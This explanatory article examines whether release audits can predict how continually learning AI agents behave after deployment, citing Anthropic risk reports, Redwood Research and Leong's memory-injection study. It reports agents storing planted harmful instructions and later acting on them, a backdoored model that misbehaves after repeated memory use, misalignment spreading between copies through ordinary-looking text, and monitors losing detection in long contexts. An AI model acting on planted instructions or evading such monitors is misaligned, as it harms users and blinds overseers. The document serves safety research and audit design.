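Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that these arrangements are voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what the evaluators see and investigate. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*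 (2026) adds that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

According to Clubic, Anthropic does not let METR's team see customer data, a restriction that may be especially important for agents that learn on the job. A customer's memory bank is presumably customer data, so the team could review how Anthropic audits deployed agents but might not be able to audit a customer's agent. It should have less difficulty auditing the agents that Anthropic's own staff use, so those would be a practical place to start testing checkpoints.

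## What is lost when an audit leaves deployment conditions out?

An audit that uses no accumulated memory avoids the problem of customer data altogether. The developer tests the agent as it will be on its first day of deployment, finds that it behaves well, and infers that it will still behave well after months of use. The less reliable that inference is, the more the developer loses by choosing this option, the cheapest of the three.

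### What the inference requires

For an audit that leaves out deployment conditions to predict how an agent will behave once deployed, learning must change the agent's conduct only slightly, the audit must have covered the situations that matter, and the agent's motives must stay the same.

A simple bound shows how change and coverage combine. Suppose the audit establishes that the agent misbehaves at a rate of at most u in the kinds of situation it covered, and that learning adds at most δ to this rate. A share c of the agent's real work lies outside those situations, and there the agent misbehaves at rate w. If the audit presents the covered situations in realistic proportions, the agent's overall rate is at most

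(1 − c)(u + δ) + c·w.

After 1,000 clean runs, u is 0.3 percent. With invented values of 0.5 percent for δ, 2 percent for c and 20 percent for w, the bound is 1.2 percent, four times u. Running 30,000 clean scenarios would lower u to 0.01 percent but the bound only to 0.9 percent. An audit without deployment conditions measures only u, so the developer has to estimate δ, c and w by other means.

How little a model changes after release matters for what it knows as well as how it behaves. Developers can filter dangerous information out of the text a model trains on, and an audit may then find that the model can't help with it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a learning agent could acquire the missing information after release. Developers could also filter what the agent learns then, but a malicious user could supply the material one piece at a time,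 making it harder to detect.

Stable motives are a separate condition because a small change in what an agent believes can greatly change what it wants. In one of the post's examples, an agent values the welfare of conscious beings and later concludes that consciousness, as people usually understand it, does not exist. It might still care about welfare, as many people who hold that view do, or it might start to value something else or decide that nothing has value. The example is speculative, but the agent could record the whole update as one readable sentence in a memory file, well within any size limit.

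### Rare faults that memory could make common

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes coherent from context-dependent misalignment. Misalignment is coherent if a single, broadly consistent set of bad aims influences most of what a model does. It is context-dependent if the model behaves badly only in certain situations and is otherwise safe. Anthropic considers audits better evidence against coherent misalignment than against the context-dependent kind, because many different scenarios could reveal coherent misalignment.

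An audit of 1,000 scenarios is almost certain to reveal a fault that shows up in one scenario in 100, but it has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing a fault that shows up in one in 10,000.

Anthropic also considers context-dependent misalignment less dangerous, partly because a model that goes wrong only occasionally can't easily combine many small actions into a large harm. To do that, it would need considerable control over what it sees in later sessions, or the same trigger would have to keep appearing. A memory bank could provide either. If a rare situation leads the agent to write a bad note that it then reads every morning, a fault that the audit had only a small chance of finding could affect much of the agent's work.

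### The case for relying on a release audit

The post on continual learning is cautiously optimistic about agents that learn through text, within tight enough bounds. These agents keep the weights that the auditors tested. Their memories reach the model as text in its prompt, and the auditors have already seen how it responds to thousands of prompts. If the model's character is robust enough to resist bad advice from a user, it may also resist bad advice in its own notes, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the tests with rewarded shortcuts.

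Overseers can block or delete text memories, and read them alongside the agent's reasoning and actions. A filter on these memories has less to check than a filter on everything the agent has seen, because the agent usually keeps much less than that. A commenter on the post suggests that an agent's choice of what to remember may reveal its values more reliably than its answers do, because the choice is harder to fake.

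Memory might make some forms of oversight easier. Some reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning after they reply, so they can't fully explain their actions later. An agent with a detailed record of its past could give a better explanation, provided it was honest.

These arguments are strongest for an agent with a narrow job and a short memory. If an agent files expense claims and may keep only five pages of notes, a manager can read all of them every week. The post sets no threshold for how tight the bounds must be, and the arguments weaken as the agent's memory grows and its work becomes more varied.

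### Why readable text may not be enough

The drift experiments described earlier are the most direct evidence against this optimism, because text memories alone made agents less safe while their weights stayed fixed. Many of the entries were records of harmless tasks, so a filter for harmful entries would not be expected to remove them.

People also can't read this much text. A memory bank of 200,000 tokens contains roughly 150,000 words, which would take about ten hours to read. Reading the banks of 50,000 customers once would take one person more than 250 years of full-time work. Other models would have to do most of the reading, so the safety of text memory depends on how well they do it.

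Evidence is mixed on how easily developers can detect harmful instructions that agents find in documents and may store in memory. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), two small language models and a classifier built from 60 examples failed to flag the harmful text, but three leading models recognised it. A developer may therefore need a fairly expensive model to check memories that a cheap filter would pass.

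Length can make detection harder too. The monitor Anthropic uses on its staff's AI agents detected 87 percent of the misconduct in a difficult benchmark of 20 cases. Detection fell to 63 percent when Anthropic added 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each case, and to 32 percent when it added another 200,000 after each case. Anthropic says the last test is less like its real system, which checks a long record many times as it grows. On a separate collection of cases, detection was 87 percent with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless text in front. The tests used records of agents' actions rather than memory banks, but a memory bank would also contain a lot of harmless material.

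Redwood Research raises the possibility that one copy of a model could pass on a bad tendency through text that looks ordinary to a reader, though it calls this speculative. It expects that in current models such a tendency would either be minor or become noticeable once it led to serious misconduct.

Text memory is easier to copy than weights. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent or anyone else can copy them and start a new agent with the same personality. Copying a model's weights would mean getting several terabytes past the developer's security. Text may therefore be more dangerous in this respect, according to the post on continual learning, which generally favours text memory and describes hidden memories shared between many copies as the greater risk.

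Even an audit that read an agent's memories perfectly would miss aims the agent had not yet formed. Redwood Research argues that some aims may arise only when an agent has real powers and an ambitious task, and that jobs lasting weeks might encourage it to plan more strategically towards distant goals. A release audit could describe such a job, but it would be hard to give the agent weeks of real progress, a real budget and colleagues it had learned to influence. No experiment has shown aims arising this way, so the argument is no guide to how likely they are, but it is still a good reason not to treat a clean memory file as proof of stable motives.

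### How small details of a test produce false passes

An audit can also be wrong about the situations it appears to cover. Leong tested 29 models from three companies to see whether they would store a planted harmful instruction and act on it in a later session. Seven took the harmful action in at least nine of ten runs, and another 11 did so less often. The models had looked safer in earlier results because of factors unrelated to the models themselves.

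In a first test, 21 models passed because the document store contained no harmful document for them to retrieve. Later, a bug in the memory tool lowered the rates in a previous version of the paper, and Leong has replaced those results.

The wording of the task caused another false pass. The harmful action required sending an email, but the test asked the agent only to draft one. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 each passed all 40 of their runs, but they sent almost no email of any kind. In a follow-up that Leong describes as exploratory, the request supplied the content and asked the agent to send it.

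| Model | Harmful action when asked for a draft | Harmful action when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 runs | 20 of 20 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 runs | 5 of 20 runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 runs | 6 of 20 runs |

By the usual rule, 40 clean runs would put the true rate below about 7 percent. The rule was correct for requests to draft an email, but it gave no information about requests to send one. More generally, if o is the share of runs in which the agent has an occasion to misbehave and b is its rate of misconduct on those occasions, the audit measures

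o · b.

When o is close to zero, the result will be too, whatever b is. Leaving out deployment conditions tends to reduce o, because an agent can't misuse memories or leak a password it doesn't have.

Leong proposes two rules for such tests. The first is that a result counts as evidence about planted memories only if the agent could have retrieved the harmful document when it mattered. The second is that a defence counts as having stopped misconduct only if the undefended agent misbehaves reliably in repeated tests, and the defended and undefended agents behave alike until the defence takes effect. The second rule also guards against false alarms. In one set-up, a defence appeared to raise a model's rate of harmful actions from 0 to 100 percent, but the effect disappeared after a restart, so Leong does not treat it as a finding.

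In any release audit, auditors could report how often the agent had a chance to misbehave as well as how often it did. They could also audit an agent with a known fault to confirm that the scenarios and the judge detect it. Leong used simulated tools and makes no claim about how often deployed agents would fail. The study is more useful as a warning that an audit with a hidden mistake can look just like an audit of a safe agent.

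### How risk reports use release audits

Developers use audits to help judge whether a model is safe to deploy. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt serious harm and how likely an attempt was to succeed. The alignment audit was part of the evidence for the first assessment, along with monitoring of the model's training and of pilot use by Anthropic's staff.

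Anthropic found no sign of coherent bad goals and considered three explanations. The model might have no unknown dangerous tendencies, it might have some and be hiding them, or it might have some that the tests failed to bring out. Anthropic judged the first explanation significantly more likely, with moderate confidence. It thought any tendency the tests had missed would most probably become a problem if staff began to use the model differently, for instance with new software around it.

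The report describes some testing under realistic conditions. Anthropic's auditor can start a coding session with copies of the company's real code and real earlier sessions, but Anthropic had not measured how much realism this adds and largely did not rely on it. The pilot involved real use by staff from the start.

Anthropic also tested the audit on a model deliberately trained to misbehave only after repeated use with the same memory file. The audit failed to detect the problem, although the company's monitoring did catch the misconduct. Audits had succeeded in all the earlier exercises of this kind. Anthropic points out that its staff were not using Mythos Preview in a way that would bring out such behaviour, so a similar fault would do no harm unless their use changed. This is a reasonable defence of the rating it gave in April, but the defence would fail if the agent were given a lasting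 memory.

Section 5.5.3 of the report considers whether misalignment could spread between copies of the model during deployment. Anthropic argues that the copies can communicate only through text, such as code and internal messages, which automated monitors or employees read. If a large amount of suspicious information reached hundreds of copies within a few days, somebody would probably notice. The first attempts to spread misalignment would also probably fail, or cause misconduct that was easy to detect.

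This argument is fairly convincing for Anthropic's own offices in April 2026, and it didn't need to apply more widely because Mythos Preview was not on general release. It is less convincing for a customer's agent that changes slowly over months. There may be only one copy of the agent, the change may consist of many small notes, and it may be that nobody at Anthropic has permission to read them.

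### Redwood Research's review

In May 2026, Redwood Research reviewed how the leading companies treated this risk. It found no substantive analysis of loss of control in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 or xAI's for Grok 4.1. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 contained considerably more relevant evidence, including on monitoring, and Meta's report on Muse Spark combined its evidence into an overall assessment, but neither discussed misalignment spreading during deployment. All four models now have successors, whose accompanying documents the review does not cover.

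Redwood Research praised section 5.5.3 and largely agreed with it, but thought Anthropic had not followed through on the analysis. The report's overall risk assessments did not refer to the section, which made Redwood Research worry that Anthropic might neglect the subject in future. However, Anthropic had already addressed the subject in February 2026, when its general risk report and its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 both included a section with the same title.

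Redwood Research also objects to arguing that misalignment is unlikely to spread in the next deployment because it did not spread in earlier ones. That record would be fairly good evidence if the next deployment resembled the earlier ones, but spreading misalignment takes planning, reliability and stealth, and each new model is better at these. A developer that relied on the record could therefore remain confident until the first model capable of spreading misalignment. Anthropic partly accepts this objection, and gave its own argument from experience less weight for Mythos Preview because the model was so much more capable than its predecessor.

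Even if ability did not grow, a clean record would be weak evidence because there have been so few deployments. If a developer has had five deployments without trouble, and the next carries the same risk as each of those, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on that risk is still 45 percent. The true risk is probably far lower, but the developer needs other evidence to show that.

A developer could also argue that an AI whose misalignment arises by chance won't time its early attempts to spread, so they would probably come at bad moments and get caught. Redwood Research replies that such an AI might not try until it saw a good opportunity, but concedes that an AI with goals limited to its current task may take more risks because it can't wait for a better one.

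Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic's reports treat the spread of misalignment as a separate risk pathway, and that they discuss whether the model's motives will remain stable throughout the deployment instead of assuming they will. The second change is more important for an agent that learns on the job, because the developer would have to justify explicitly why the release audit can be used to predict the agent's later behaviour.

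Anthropic's later documents show how much a rating can depend on evidence from outside the release audit. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5 despite the model's record audit scores, citing its August risk report. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that "low" was also right for Mythos 5.2 in November, though he thinks such ratings rest more on impressions than on clear thresholds.

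### Keeping an agent close to its audited version

Developers can also design the agent so that a release audit stays informative for longer. Every way of doing this limits what the agent can learn or keep, which makes it less useful.

Agents probably lose little by relying on readable memory in ordinary office work, since people also run offices largely on written notes. They may lose much more in research. The post on continual learning quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that an AI could not invent whole new fields by writing notes to itself and would have to change its weights. He doubts that language models can do such work. If they can, but only by changing their weights, auditors may be least able to read what the agents making the largest discoveries have learned.

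Regular resets limit how much an agent can change. If a developer returns an agent to its audited state every month, no agent has more than a month of experience, and the auditor needs to simulate only one month. At the pace assumed earlier, that takes about ten days of continuous running instead of eight weeks. But the agent forgets its customer every month, and its users have to teach it the same things again. They could keep the most useful notes through each reset, though this would bring back some of the drift.

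A reset also has to remove everything that could restore a bad lesson. Leong removed the tool that agents used to recall their memories, which stopped the harmful action in eight of nine models. But in further tests, several other models found the instruction again in the document store. Deleting a memory bank may achieve little if the agent has saved the same advice in a shared folder.

Separate memory banks prevent a bad lesson from spreading between customers. Within one company, a separate bank for each project would also make it harder for the agent to confuse one client's affairs with another's. But agents with separate banks can't benefit from each other's experience. If one learns that a supplier's invoices always contain an error, the others have to discover it for themselves. The developer also has more banks to audit, and a bad lesson in one may stay hidden for longer, although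 it can do less damage.

A developer can also limit which parts of the agent learn. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests keeping safety behaviour in stable components, separate from those that learn during deployment. At present the same weights hold both a model's abilities and its refusals, so learning one thing can overwrite another. He gives the example of a coding assistant whose users occasionally object, many with good reason, when it refuses a request. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies them, it will gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it.

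A fixed component would prevent that, but it would also prevent the assistant from learning about legitimate exceptions, so a security tester would have to explain her job every time. Separation is easier for text, since a developer can keep the agent's instructions in a file that it can't edit. That offers only partial protection, because in several of the drift experiments the agents became less safe while their instructions stayed the same.

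Developers could also stop the agent from learning from particular events. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an agent that learns by updating its weights could delay each update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on, probably without losing much ability. But the agent would learn nothing from rejected work, including work the monitor rejected by mistake.

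Competition may determine how strictly developers can limit their agents' learning. According to the post, once learning agents are common, someone will release an open-source agent without such limits. If that agent is much more capable, commercial developers will be under pressure to loosen the limits on their own agents. They might instead keep their least restricted agents for internal use and a few trusted partners. Customers would then have agents that stay closer to their audited versions. The agents that change most would work inside the AI companies, where they could do particular damage by interfering with the development of later models.

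For agents that learn by updating their weights, the remaining proposal is the daily character training mentioned earlier. According to the post, these training methods should improve, and correcting an agent soon after it makes a mistake could work better than adding another line to its instructions. But it is unclear whether a method that teaches an agent new skills on the job will teach it values equally well. The retraining could also remove useful habits that resemble bad ones, such as quickly approving a trusted supplier's invoices. And each round produces a slightly different agent, so the developer would still have to test whether the retraining had worked.
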